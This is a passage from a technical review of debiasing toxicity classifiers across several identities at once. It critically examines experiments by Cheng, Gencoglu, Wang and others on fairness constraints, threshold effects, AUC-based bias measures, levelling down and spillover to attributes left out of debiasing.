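They also tested the effect of giving one bias more weight. On Instagram, they kept one weight at 0.5 and raised the other from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Raising the weight on one bias reduced that bias but increased the other. For instance, raising the weight on swear words from 0.75 to 1 increased dialect bias. So even with joint training, a site has to decide how much of one bias to accept to reduce the other.

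### Which comparison produced the scores

Cheng and colleagues don't say whether the scores in their two tables use the overall or the pairwise comparison, only that they follow Dixon and colleagues and Gencoglu, who both used the overall one. The two tables appear to use the same measure in every row, which makes them easier to read than the table for gender, race and religion.

A rough calculation also suggests that the table's scores use the overall comparison. A test set contains about 16 toxic comments in the Latino group and 26 in the Asian group. With so few comments, a classifier that missed about half of the toxic comments in every group would, by chance alone, get a false negative score for race of about 27 points on the overall comparison. On the pairwise sum it would get nearly 90, which is above the highest score in the table, 69. The calculation isn't conclusive, because Cheng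 and colleagues tested on ten different splits of the data. If they averaged the error rates over those splits before comparing groups, both figures would be lower.

For swear words the question makes no difference, because both comparisons give the same sum when two groups cover every thread.

### The comparison or the joint training

The joint pairwise classifier differs from most of the baselines in two ways: it covers both biases, and it compares groups in pairs. The tables offer two routes for separating these effects, both starting from the best single-bias classifier of its type. The figures are reductions in total bias, in points:

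| Change | Jigsaw | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| *Starting from constraints* | | |
| Overall to pairwise comparison | 24 | 9 |
| One bias to both (and constraints to reward) | 2 | 0.5 |
| *Starting from reward* | | |
| One bias to both | 16 | 1 |
| Overall to pairwise comparison | 6 | 16 |

On three of the four routes, most of the gain comes from changing the comparison and little from joint training. This is true of the Jigsaw constraint route even with the misprinted total, which would reduce the 24 to 14. The exception is the reward route on Jigsaw, where covering both identities accounted for 16 of the 22 points.

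Neither route isolates a single cause. The last step from constraints to the joint classifier also changes the training method. On the reward route, the older method combines false positive and false negative bias with a different formula and gives them a different weight. Two more classifiers would separate the causes: one with pairwise constraints on both identities, and one with a pairwise reward for a single identity. The weight test on Instagram included a classifier of the second kind, because setting one weight to zero leaves only the other bias in the reward.

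The swear-word rows also give reason to doubt that the change of comparison produced all of the gain credited to it. In those rows, the overall and pairwise constraints measure the same gap, although the pairwise one may limit it more tightly. The two classifiers have similar swear-word scores, as expected (8.6 and 7.4), but their dialect scores are 82.3 and 58.0, even though neither had a constraint on dialect. A tighter limit or chance variation in training therefore moved the total by 25 points, about as much as the change of comparison seemed to achieve on Jigsaw.

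Given that, joint training's leads of 2 points and half a point over the best single-bias classifiers are too small to count as evidence. Cheng and colleagues report that most differences are statistically significant, but they used McNemar's test, which checks whether two classifiers make different numbers of mistakes, not whether one has smaller gaps between groups.

### Verdicts early and late in a thread

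The classifier makes a prediction at every step, so Cheng and colleagues could track bias as more text arrived. On Instagram, total bias fell as the classifiers saw more comments. A site that used such a classifier to intervene early would act when its errors differed most between identity groups.

On Jigsaw, bias generally rose as the classifiers processed more words, though for the joint classifiers it levelled off or fell after about 50 words. Cheng and colleagues suggest that bias rose because a single word carries less meaning than a whole comment. A classifier may also give nearly every comment the same label after only a few words, which would keep the gaps between groups small even if the labels were inaccurate.

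## How much of the gain comes from flagging fewer comments

A classifier can also narrow its gaps on complete comments by flagging less. Suppose the invented site with 10,000 comments raises its threshold, and all its false positive rates fall by three-quarters:

| | Muslims | Christians | All comments | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 20% | 5% | 8% | 15 points |
| Higher threshold | 5% | 1.25% | 2% | 3.75 points |

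FPED also falls by three-quarters, but the classifier is still four times as likely to flag a harmless comment about Muslims as one about Christians. The change helps people who write about Islam, because the site now wrongly flags 40 of their 800 harmless comments instead of 160. But it requires no debiasing, and it leaves more abuse up and may widen the gaps in false negative rate.

### Gencoglu's four experiments

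All of Gencoglu's classifiers flagged fewer comments after training with fairness constraints. Each cell below gives the result without constraints, then with them. The overall false positive rates are estimates calculated from precision, recall and base rate using Chouldechova's equation.

| Data and groups | Precision | Recall | Overall FPR | FPED (points) | FNED (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
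| Jigsaw, two genders | 39% → 59% | 75% → 49% | 15% → 4% | 11.6 → 3.1 | 3.1 → 0.1 |
| Gab, three topics of hate speech | 34% → 46% | 65% → 48% | 11% → 5% | 96.8 → 64.4 | 23.6 → 22.8 |
| Twitter, five languages | 70% → 78% | 79% → 70% | 11% → 6% | 48.8 → 26.3 | 129.3 → 131.6 |
| Wikipedia, older and recent comments | 73% → 91% | 82% → 78% | 8% → 2% | 0.4 → 0.0 | 1.3 → 0.1 |

On Jigsaw, total bias fell from 14.7 points to 3.1, but the share of toxic comments that the classifier missed rose from 25% to 51%. Of every 10,000 comments, about 1,140 of which are toxic, the classifier flagged roughly 2,190 before debiasing and 950 after. It made about 950 fewer wrong flags and 300 fewer correct ones.

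FPED accounts for most of the drop in bias. It fell by 73%, and the overall false positive rate fell by about 71%, so the gap shrank almost in proportion to the rate, as in the invented example. The drop in FNED, from 3.1 points to 0.1, is weaker evidence of reduced bias than its size suggests, because the test set contains only about 1,000 toxic comments for each gender. With so few comments, a classifier that treated both genders the same would typically score about 2 points by chance.

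Gencoglu concludes that the constraints reduced bias and even improved the classifier. F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.54, and accuracy from 83.7% to 90.2%. However, the unconstrained classifier was less accurate than one that never flags anything, which scores 88.6% on these data. It flagged almost twice as many comments as were toxic. A higher threshold alone might have improved both figures, but Gencoglu didn't test this. A fair comparison would be to raise the unconstrained classifier's threshold until it flagged 950 comments per 10,000, then measure its bias again.

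On Gab, constraints on posts about religion, race and nationality reduced total bias by 27.5%, and almost all of that reduction came from false positives. But the overall false positive rate fell by more than half, while FPED fell by only a third. The average gap between a group's false positive rate and the overall rate therefore grew relative to the overall rate, from about three times that rate to more than four times.

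Gencoglu noticed that the constraints reduced false positives but increased misses, and explains this for Jigsaw and Gab, where most of the bias came from false positives. Rates close to zero have little room to differ between groups, so lowering them reduces the bias. The same shift happened on Twitter and Wikipedia, where most of the bias came from misses, and Gencoglu has no explanation for it. On Twitter, the gaps in false positive rates were still large enough for the penalties on them to push scores down. This can't explain the shift on Wikipedia, where FPED was under half a point from the start.

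### The joint classifier flags less too

Cheng and colleagues report better accuracy and F1 for every debiased classifier in their experiment on gender, race and religion. They don't report precision or recall, but both follow from accuracy, F1 and the base rate. If *E* is the share of comments that the classifier gets wrong, the share that it correctly flags is:

$$\text{correct flags} = \frac{E}{2} \times \frac{F_1}{1-F_1}$$

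The joint classifier gets 9.99% of comments wrong and has an F1 of 0.547, so it correctly flags 6.0% of all comments. Since 11.4% of comments are toxic, it catches 53% of the toxic ones. The last two columns below are estimated the same way.

| Constraints on | Accuracy | AUC | Comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 85.1% | 87.8 | 19.2% | 31% |
| Gender | 89.8% | 87.7 | 11.2% | 46% |
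| Race | 89.5% | 87.2 | 11.9% | 44% |
| Religion | 89.4% | 87.7 | 12.5% | 42% |
| Gender and race | 89.1% | 87.4 | 13.1% | 41% |
| Gender and religion | 89.7% | 87.6 | 11.6% | 44% |
| Race and religion | 90.1% | 86.9 | 10.4% | 48% |
| All three | 90.0% | 87.6 | 10.7% | 47% |

AUC is the chance, here in percent, that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. Joint training barely changed it, from 87.8 to 87.6, so the joint classifier is no better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones. Its accuracy rose by 5 points because it flags only slightly more than half as many comments, and that accuracy is only 1.4 points higher than that of a classifier that never flags anything.

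Classifiers that flag fewer comments also tend to have less bias. This holds without exception for total bias among the four classifiers that Cheng and colleagues scored on the overall comparison. It also holds among the four scored on the within-identity comparison, except that the joint classifier has slightly less bias than the one for race and religion despite flagging slightly more comments. The race and religion classifier flags the fewest comments of all, which could explain why it had the lowest gender bias in the earlier results even though it left gender out.

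Flagging fewer comments can't fully explain the gain, though. The classifier trained for religion flags a third fewer comments than the baseline, but its bias on gender and race is slightly higher. Its false positive gaps may have narrowed while its false negative gaps widened. Cheng and colleagues published only the sum of the two, so their results can't confirm this.

The number of flags could also explain why bias rises with F1 during joint training, which Cheng and colleagues describe as an inherent trade-off. A classifier that flags almost nothing has an F1 near zero and hardly any bias. As it learns to catch abuse and flags more comments, its F1 can rise, and so can its bias, because its decisions can now differ between groups.

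### Measures that don't depend on the threshold

Overall AUC could hide a change in how a classifier treats a small group, because most pairs of comments don't involve that group. Borkan and colleagues therefore split the comments into those that mention a group and all the others, which they call the background, and calculate three AUCs for each group. Take eight comments with these invented scores:

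| Comments | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mention Muslims | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.90 |
| Background | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.80 |

| Measure | Pairs it compares | Result here | A low value warns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless comments about the group | 4 of 4 in the right order, or 1.0 | Poor judgement within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Toxic background comments and harmless comments about the group | 3 of 4, or 0.75 | False positives for the group |
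| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Harmless background comments and toxic comments about the group | 4 of 4, or 1.0 | Missed abuse about the group |

The classifier scores every toxic comment about Muslims above every harmless one, and does the same for background comments. But it gives a harmless comment about Muslims 0.70 and a toxic background comment 0.60, so no single threshold separates toxic from harmless. At a threshold of 0.95 it flags nothing, so FPED and FNED are both zero, but the BPSN AUC is still 0.75. Training can raise that AUC only by changing the scores. Lowering every score for comments about Muslims by 0.15 would bring all three AUCs to 1.0.

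A classifier can also score a group's comments too high while still ranking every toxic comment above every harmless one. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues added two average equality gaps, one for toxic comments and one for harmless ones. Each gap is how often a comment about the group outscores a background comment with the same label, minus 0.5, so it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and is zero when neither tends to score higher. In one simulation with a small upward shift in the group's scores, the BPSN and BNSP AUCs were at least 0.99, but both gaps were 0.42.

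Between the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model, BPSN AUC on template sentences with the word "homosexual" rose from 0.43 to 0.91. The first version had scored harmless sentences with that word above toxic sentences without it more often than not. Yet the first version's subgroup AUC was 0.98, so it could tell toxic from harmless when both sentences contained the word. On real comments, the sixth version improved mainly on those shorter than 100 characters, which Jigsaw's added training data had targeted most.

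With these measures for all seven Jigsaw groups, Cheng and colleagues could tell whether joint training had corrected the scores or mostly reduced the number of flags. A higher BPSN AUC for comments about Black people or Muslims would be evidence of a correction. If none of the measures had changed, the site could probably get most of the benefit by raising the baseline's threshold. BPSN AUC also suits small groups, since it doesn't use their few toxic comments. But a site makes decisions at one threshold, so it would still need to compare error rates there, with both classifiers flagging the same number of comments.

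### Mapping the trade-off

Each of these experiments reports one version of each classifier, although a site could accept a little more bias for better accuracy, or the reverse. *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a range of Pareto-optimal classifiers, meaning that no available alternative improves one goal without making the other worse. A second network learns to produce the weights for these classifiers, so a site can compare their results before choosing. Producing five versions took about 260 minutes, compared with 500 for training them separately.

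The method aims for equal accuracy across two groups by adding a penalty on the squared difference between their classification losses, weighted so that the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The experiments used BERT on tweets in African American or Standard American English, and on Civil Comments that mention men or women. Without the penalty, overall accuracy was 88.84% on the tweets, with a gap of 5.88 points between dialects, and 84.68% on the comments, with a gap of 3.88 points between genders. The penalty narrowed the gap by 0.9 points more on the tweets, and 1.5 points more on the comments, than a penalty designed to equalise false negative rates. Overall accuracy was the same with either penalty.

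An earlier version of the work, Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Fairly Accurate*, shows what happened to each dialect when they gave fairness more weight:

| Training goal | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, African American English | Accuracy, Standard American English | FPR on test tweets, African American English | FPR on test tweets, Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
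| Accuracy only | 92.03% | 88.13% | 94.27% | 13.27% | 4.63% |
| Both equally | 91.76% | 90.62% | 92.42% | 10.21% | 6.14% |
| Equal accuracy only | 91.50% | 91.45% | 91.54% | 8.79% | 7.26% |

Closing the first 4.3 points of the accuracy gap lowered overall accuracy by only 0.27 points, and closing the last 1.7 points lowered it by about as much again. Unlike in Gencoglu's experiments, the false positive rates for the two dialects moved in opposite directions, so flagging fewer tweets overall doesn't explain the smaller gap. But the test set contains only about 60 harmless tweets in African American English, so the drop in their false positive rate from 13.27% to 8.79% comes from about three tweets. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 20 more tweets in Standard American English.

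Equal accuracy can also hide opposite mistakes. Annotators labelled 96% of the tweets in African American English as toxic, so a classifier that flagged all of them would be 96% accurate on those tweets by the annotators' labels, while wrongly flagging every harmless one. Both papers balance two groups of one identity at a time. Gupta and colleagues say the method for mapping trade-offs can handle more goals, so a site could in principle use it to compare joint and single-identity debiasing at the same accuracy.

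### Equality that leaves people worse off

Levelling down means reducing a gap by making the better-off group, or everyone, worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it often results from measuring fairness only as a difference between groups. They object mainly to harming one group when that isn't necessary to help another, because such harm is arbitrary, can stigmatise people, and wastes a chance to improve things for disadvantaged groups. One possible defence is that equality has value even when it benefits nobody directly. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that researchers rarely measure what they would need to justify the harm on those grounds.

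Gencoglu's Jigsaw result is a clear case of levelling down for the people whom abusive comments target. Judging from the FNED scores, the classifier missed between 22% and 28% of toxic comments about each gender before debiasing, and about 51% afterwards. The miss rates for comments about men and women became almost equal because the classifier got much worse at catching both.

Maheshwari (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Allocation Unfairness Across the Machine Learning Pipeline*, tested how often this happens with four debiasing methods. The data included hate speech on Twitter, with groups defined by age, race, gender and country, along with photographs of faces and two sets of written answers about people's health or numeracy. Differential fairness, a common score for combined groups, is the logarithm of the ratio between the best-treated group's performance and the worst-treated group's.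 If a classifier catches 50% of positive cases in one group and 60% in another, the score is 0.18. If it catches 65% and 95%, both groups are better off, but the score rises to 0.38, which counts as less fair.

In the test on faces, a method called FairGrad, which adjusts how much each group counts during training, raised the false positive rate from 8% to 14% for the best-treated group and from 36% to 39% for the worst-treated. The differential fairness score still improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34. The benefits of debiasing also shrank as Maheshwari added identities. In the face test, the best method improved the result for the worst-treated group by 26 points with one attribute but by only 3 points with four. Maheshwari attributes this to the combined groups getting smaller.

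*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind that chapter, concludes that popular methods don't improve on a simple baseline. That may be too harsh, because the thesis counts any loss for either the best-treated or the worst-treated group as levelling down. In one such case, on the faces, the best-treated group's false positive rate rose from 8% to 9% while the worst-treated group's fell from 36% to 34%.

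The verdict also relies on a flawed replacement score. Part of the score divides the best-treated group's error rate by the worst-treated group's, and a higher result counts as less fair. This ratio is highest when the two error rates are equal, so equality counts as the least fair outcome on this part of the score. Reporting the worst-treated group's error rates directly would be simpler and safer.

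Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum performance for every group, which they call levelling up. Gencoglu's method can do this too, with a lower limit on recall in the training objective. For example, a site could add to the joint objective a requirement to catch at least 70% of toxic comments about each group:

$$\text{FNR}_{tj} \le 0.30 \quad \text{for every group } j \text{ of every identity } t$$

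A classifier that flags nothing would violate all of these recall minimums, and so would one that misses half of all toxic comments about each group. But a minimum doesn't make the classifier better at ranking comments. If its AUC stays at about 88, catching more abuse means flagging more harmless comments, and a strict limit on false positives may be impossible to meet. Neither Gencoglu nor Cheng and colleagues trained a version with a recall minimum, so their experiments don't show how much of the reduction in bias would remain under one.

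## Other ways to cover several identities in one toxicity classifier

Besides constraining error rates, researchers have tried to debias toxicity classifiers for several identities by changing the training comments, making the network predict more than toxicity and, with large language models, rewriting the prompt. In the broadest recent test, Wang and colleagues compared nine such methods on race, gender and religion, and found that none reduced every kind of bias for every identity.

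They sorted comments by word lists instead of human labels. For example, a comment counts as about Muslims if it contains a word from the Muslim list and none from the Christian or Jewish lists. They left out comments that use an insult to refer to a group. The larger of their two samples has 2,000 test comments for each gender and racial group and 1,000 for each religious group, while the smaller has between 200 and 800 per group. The results below come from the larger sample unless stated otherwise. Bias is total bias on the within-identity comparison, in percentage points.

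### Six standard methods on BERT and RoBERTa

Three of the methods change the training comments. Group balancing uses equal numbers of comments about each group, and group-class balancing also evens out how many of them are toxic. Word swapping adds copies of comments in which words for one group replace words for another, such as "Christian" for "Muslim". The other three change how the network learns. Extra dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and an attention penalty makes it spread its attention over more words. Causal debiasing favours features that predict toxicity whichever group a comment mentions.

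Wang and colleagues also measured how much a classifier's predicted probability changes, on average, when the words for one group replace those for another. The table shows their results for three versions of BERT. They trained a separate classifier for each identity, so each total is the sum of three classifiers' biases.

| Training | Race | Gender | Religion | Total | Swap sensitivity, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
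| No debiasing | 10.5 | 12.0 | 36.7 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Word swapping | 24.3 | 9.6 | 29.8 | 63.7 | 0.5 |
| Extra dropout | 11.6 | 5.0 | 33.1 | 49.7 | 3.4 |

Word swapping lowered swap sensitivity for every identity, on both samples and with both BERT and RoBERTa. But it more than doubled BERT's race bias and also raised RoBERTa's. Reacting to both swapped words in the same way doesn't equalise errors if comments about one group are harder to classify. The classifier's earlier, unequal reaction to the words may even have offset some of that difference. A site that tested its classifier only by swapping words would think the correction had worked, even though the gap in errors for race had grown.

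Extra dropout gave the lowest total of the seven BERT versions, mostly by reducing gender bias. It slightly increased race bias.

### One classifier for all identities or one for each

Wang and colleagues repeated these tests with a single classifier trained on comments about all three identities. Without any debiasing, the total bias was:

| Model and sample | Three separate classifiers | One classifier |
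|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger sample | 59.2 | 47.9 |
| BERT, smaller sample | 33.7 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, larger sample | 61.0 | 66.5 |
| RoBERTa, smaller sample | 70.5 | 47.0 |

For each model, the better choice differs between the two samples. Debiasing doesn't produce a clearer pattern. On the larger sample, the single classifier had the lower total in six of 14 comparisons, counting the version without debiasing.

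This tests joint training data. It differs from a test of the joint objective because nothing in the training limits the gaps in error rates, and because the single classifier sees about three times as many comments as each separate one. The results also can't show spillover, because each separate classifier was scored only on its own identity. A classifier trained on comments about race might do badly on comments about gender, and the totals in the middle column would not include that.

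All six methods raised the total for the single BERT classifier, from 47.9 to between 52.8 and 69.6, but five of the six lowered it for the single RoBERTa classifier. Much of this is probably chance, since even with 1,000 comments about Christians, the false negative rate would have a standard error of around 5 points at the Jigsaw base rate.

Two other findings support that reading. Wang and colleagues tried to use classifiers' error gaps on a validation set to predict which would have the smallest gaps on the test set, and did no better than chance. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, trained more than a dozen language models to detect toxicity. When they changed only a model's random starting point between runs, its fairness could vary even more than its accuracy. A site that trains several versions and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap may therefore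 have picked one whose gap was small by chance, unless it has far more labelled comments than these researchers had.

### Penalising reliance on identity words

Wang and colleagues had more success with a method that acts on the words themselves. Several techniques can estimate how much each word in a comment contributed to its toxicity score. If "Muslims" accounts for most of a high score, the classifier is reacting to the group more than to what the comment says about it. During training, the software calculates these contributions for the words on the group lists and adds them to the loss as a penalty:

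$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the classification loss, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average contribution of the group words, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The effect differed by identity:

- For race, the gap in false negative rate fell substantially, and so did swap sensitivity.
- For gender, the gaps in false negative rate and accuracy both fell.
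- For religion, the gaps in false negative rate, false positive rate and accuracy all fell.

Most of these results appear only in charts, but a table gives figures for race with one technique, integrated gradients. The gap in false negative rate fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, and accuracy dropped by one point, to 78%. The gap in false positive rate rose from 1.0 to more than 3 points.

These figures may be better than a site could achieve. For each fairness measure, Wang and colleagues chose the value of α that best balanced accuracy and that measure on validation data. The classifier with the small gap in false negative rate can therefore differ from the one with the best result for false positives, but a site has to run a single classifier. They also trained for one identity at a time, because the calculations take a lot of computing, so nobody knows whether one penalty on the words for all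 three identities would work as well.

The method doesn't need a complete word list. For gender, the full list has 222 words for each group, but a penalty on only five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her") did almost as well. This helps with race and religion, where people keep inventing new terms.

Combining the penalty with balanced data or word swapping reduced swap sensitivity to almost zero in some versions. But the table of combined methods doesn't include accuracy, and a classifier that gives every comment the same answer would also score zero.

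### Language models told to be fair

A site can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a comment is toxic, without training anything. Wang and colleagues did this with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Their plain prompt defines toxicity, gives the comment and asks for a yes or no. Another version adds a fairness instruction, which asks the model not to rely on stereotypes or biases about the identity they were testing (race, gender or religion).

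| Model | Prompt | Race | Gender | Religion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Plain | 21.6 | 4.6 | 39.8 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Fairness instruction | 5.7 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3, 4B | Plain | 20.4 | 5.1 | 26.2 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3, 4B | Fairness instruction | 15.4 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3, 8B | Plain | 12.8 | 0.9 | 45.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3, 8B | Fairness instruction | 16.8 | 6.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 |

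Adding one sentence cut Llama's total bias by almost two-thirds, to the lowest of any classifier on the larger sample. In all three models, the sentence reduced religion bias but increased gender bias, and it barely changed the largest model's total. Llama is also much less accurate than BERT, at 66% compared with 78% on comments about race.

The smaller sample suggests how the instruction works. On comments about religion, Llama's gap in false positive rate fell from 31.9 points to 4.0, but its gap in false negative rate rose from 8.3 to 36.4. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the false positive gap fell from 17.4 to 3.1 and the false negative gap rose from 5.9 to 26.7. Llama's accuracy on these comments, most of which are harmless, rose from 65% to 87%. Most likely, the plain prompt made the models flag far too many comments and the instruction made them flag fewer. They then wrongly flagged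 harmless comments at similar rates across religions, but the share of abuse they missed varied more from one religion to another.

Two other prompts were less reliable. Asking the model to imagine a world without bias about the identity lowered the total for the smaller Qwen3 model but slightly raised it for the other two. Showing the model a few labelled examples halved Llama's total but raised the smaller Qwen3 model's.

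Wang and colleagues tested only single-identity debiasing, because each fairness prompt named only the identity under test. They did not try a prompt that names race, gender and religion together, or score the race prompt on comments about gender, though both would be easy to do. They also left out models that reason in writing before they answer, so these results may not carry over to the larger models that a site might use as moderators today.

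Asking a model to check itself for bias worked badly. The smaller Qwen3 model flagged only 86 of its 4,000 answers on race as biased, and those answers had lower swap sensitivity than the rest. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399 of the same answers, which had about twice the swap sensitivity of the others. Simply ranking the answers by how much the group words contributed to them worked far better. The half with the highest contributions had an average swap sensitivity of 5.02, compared with 0.09 for the other half.

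### Teaching the network about groups, or hiding them

Older studies took opposite approaches to what the network learns about the groups in a comment. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, trained a network to predict toxicity and nine group labels together. They expected that a network trained to recognise "gay" as the name of a group would be less likely to mistake it for a sign of abuse. The toxicity and group predictions share every layer except the last, and the loss weights toxicity at 0.6 and the group labels at 0.4. Most of the Jigsaw comments have no group labels, so they first used another classifier to predict them.

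BPSN AUC was about 5% to 7% higher than with the best ordinary network for comments about gay people, Black people, Muslims and Jewish people. That measure doesn't depend on a threshold, so the gain can't come from flagging fewer comments. Precision and recall on all comments were also higher.

But the shared predictions may not account for all of the improvement. Vaidya and colleagues also tripled the loss weight of every harmless comment that mentions a group, which discourages false positives on those comments. They don't report results for an ordinary toxicity classifier trained with the same extra weight.

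In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) tried to remove information about which group a comment mentions from BERT's representation of the comment. Their classifier has four outputs on top of BERT. One predicts toxicity, and the others predict whether the comment mentions any group, which of five identities it concerns, and which of 24 groups it names. Training improves all four outputs, but it can also adjust BERT itself to make a chosen output worse. If this works, BERT's representation of "I hate Muslims" still contains the hatred but no longer identifies the target.

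The version they recommend keeps the information that a comment mentions some group but removes the identity and the specific group. Its toxicity F1 was 0.64, the same as without the correction. Masking the group words in the text, a cruder method, lowered F1 to 0.55.

To see whether the correction helps with unfamiliar groups, Schäfer and colleagues removed all comments about religion from the training data, then tested on 7,514 of them. F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.58 with the recommended version and to 0.59 with a version that removes only the specific group. On the other comments, F1 fell by 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. They ran each version only once, and differences this small could easily come from the random starting point.

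It's also doubtful that the recommended version lost much information about which group a comment mentions. The average F1 for naming the specific group was 0.07 with the uncorrected network and 0.08 with the recommended one. Training the recommended network to detect that a comment mentions some group had added information about which group, and the correction mostly removed that added information. The published results don't show whether bias fell, because they give an F1 score for each group but no false positive or false negative rates. The F1 scores for Christians, Muslims and Jewish people were within 0.03 of each other both before and after the correction.

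One study made a network better at recognising groups, the other tried to make it worse, and both report an improvement. They used different networks and measures, so the results don't strictly conflict. But Schäfer and colleagues also trained a version that predicts toxicity and all three kinds of group information together, much as Vaidya's network does, and its toxicity F1 was again 0.64. How well BERT represents the groups seems to make little difference to its overall performance on toxicity, but the effect on the gaps between groups is still unknown.

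### A separate output for each group

*Same Same, But Different* (Gupta, Lee and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that abuse of women and abuse of men take different forms, which is also why Cheng and colleagues compared groups only within an identity. Its network has one shared layer followed by three branches, for all comments, comments about men and comments about women.

A comment such as "I hate men" is a problem for the branch for women. Ordinary multi-task training needs a label for every branch, so it would mark the comment as non-toxic towards women, and that branch would learn that "I hate" is harmless. Gupta and colleagues instead skip the comment in that branch, so the comment trains only the shared layer, the branch for men and the branch for all comments.

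With ordinary labels, the branches caught at most 12% of toxic comments about either gender. The new rule raised this to 29% for comments about men and 31% for comments about women, compared with 24% or less for three entirely separate networks. The false positive rate rose slightly, to between 4% and 5%. The classifier catches more abuse of both groups rather than levelling down, although it still misses about seven in ten toxic comments.

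It's unclear whether the gap between men and women narrowed. In the main results, recall differs by 0.2 points for the separate networks and 2.5 for the shared one. The confusion matrices in the same paper imply differences of 4.9 and 2.7 points respectively, which would reverse the conclusion.

Picking a branch at the time of use requires identifying which group a comment mentions. Covering the seven Jigsaw groups would require seven branches, and a site would need a rule for comments about Black women when the branches for women and for Black people give different results.

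### Retraining on false alarms

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, use the classifier's own mistakes and ignore which group they concern. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a toxicity classifier and run it on a validation set.
2. Collect every harmless text that it wrongly flags.
3. In each text, find the word that contributes most to a second classifier's decision and replace it with a random word. Repeat until the second classifier changes its decision.
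4. Add the altered texts to the training data as harmless examples and retrain.

They tested the method on tweets whose dialect suggests that the writer is African American, Hispanic, Asian or white. The groups describe who wrote a tweet, and all four fall under one kind of identity, race or ethnicity. The method met their three criteria in 48 of 60 runs: bias fell by at least 4%, no group's false positive rate rose, and F1 fell by no more than 5%. In those runs, bias fell by an average of 8.2%.

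In one typical run, the false positive rate fell from 9.5% to 8.6% for white authors and from an average of 20.7% to 18.5% for the other three groups. Both rates fell by about a tenth, so the gap shrank because the classifier made fewer false positives for all groups. The other groups' rate was still more than twice as high. F1 hardly changed, so the classifier probably didn't miss much more abuse.

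One of the methods that Shrestha and Srinivasan used for comparison resamples the training data to help a chosen group. When it targeted African American authors, it cut the gap by 60%, but the false positive rate rose to 31% for white authors and 35% for the others. When it targeted Hispanic authors, the gap widened by 25%.

### Adjusting the decisions afterwards

Baldini and colleagues corrected the outputs of trained classifiers without retraining them. One of their methods changes some predictions at random, with probabilities chosen to even out error rates between groups with the smallest loss of accuracy. Another transforms the scores under a limit on the gaps between groups, which lets a site choose how much accuracy to give up. On religion, the second method halved the gap for one model while reducing accuracy by 2%.

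They mainly compared comments that mention any religion with comments that mention none, and did the same for race and gender. Like Gencoglu's comparison on Gab, this can't detect unequal treatment of groups within an identity. They chose broad groups partly because most specific groups made up far less than 1% of the data.

### What a site needs to know about its comments

Of these methods, only the fairness instruction and the altered false alarms work without group information, although a site still needs that information to check the result. None of the older methods was compared with the same method applied to a single identity.

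| Method | Compares groups within an identity? | Group information it needs | Tested against single-identity training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing or word swapping (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Word lists, for training | Yes, with no consistent winner |
| Penalty on group words (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Word lists, for training | No, one identity at a time only |
| Fairness instruction (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | None | No, each prompt names one identity |
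| Predicting groups (Vaidya and colleagues) | No, compares each group with other comments | Labels, for training | No |
| Hiding groups (Schäfer and colleagues) | No, reports F1 for each group | Labels, for training | No |
| Separate outputs (Gupta and colleagues) | Yes, men and women | Labels, for training and for every new comment | No, covers gender only |
| Altered false alarms (Shrestha and Srinivasan) | Yes, four ethnic groups | None | No, covers ethnicity only |
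| Adjusted outputs (Baldini and colleagues) | Mostly no, compares mention with no mention | Labels, to fit the adjustment | No |

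## What happens to the identities left out, in other kinds of model

Spillover is the effect, good or bad, that debiasing for one identity has on the bias measured for another. In the two Jigsaw experiments, training to reduce gender bias reduced race bias in one and increased it in the other. Researchers have tested spillover more widely in language models and in models that make predictions from records about people. They have also compared debiasing for several identities at once with debiasing for a single identity, in medical image models and word embeddings.

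### How often the other attribute suffers

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023), Chen, Sarro and colleagues tested 11 debiasing methods on five datasets. The models predicted income, reoffending, credit default and, in two datasets, use of health care. Each dataset records two attributes, sex and either race or age. The researchers debiased models for one attribute and measured fairness on the other, repeating every experiment 20 times. Ten pairings of a dataset with an attribute, four types of model and three fairness measures gave 120 scenarios per method.

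The table shows how often each of six methods made the model less fair on the other attribute. The last column counts only cases where the change was large and statistically significant.

| Method | How it works | Less fair | Much less fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds artificial training examples to balance the groups | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | Changes uncertain predictions to favour the disadvantaged group | 85.0% | 68.3% |
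| Meta Fair Classifier | Trains under fairness constraints | 81.7% | 69.2% |
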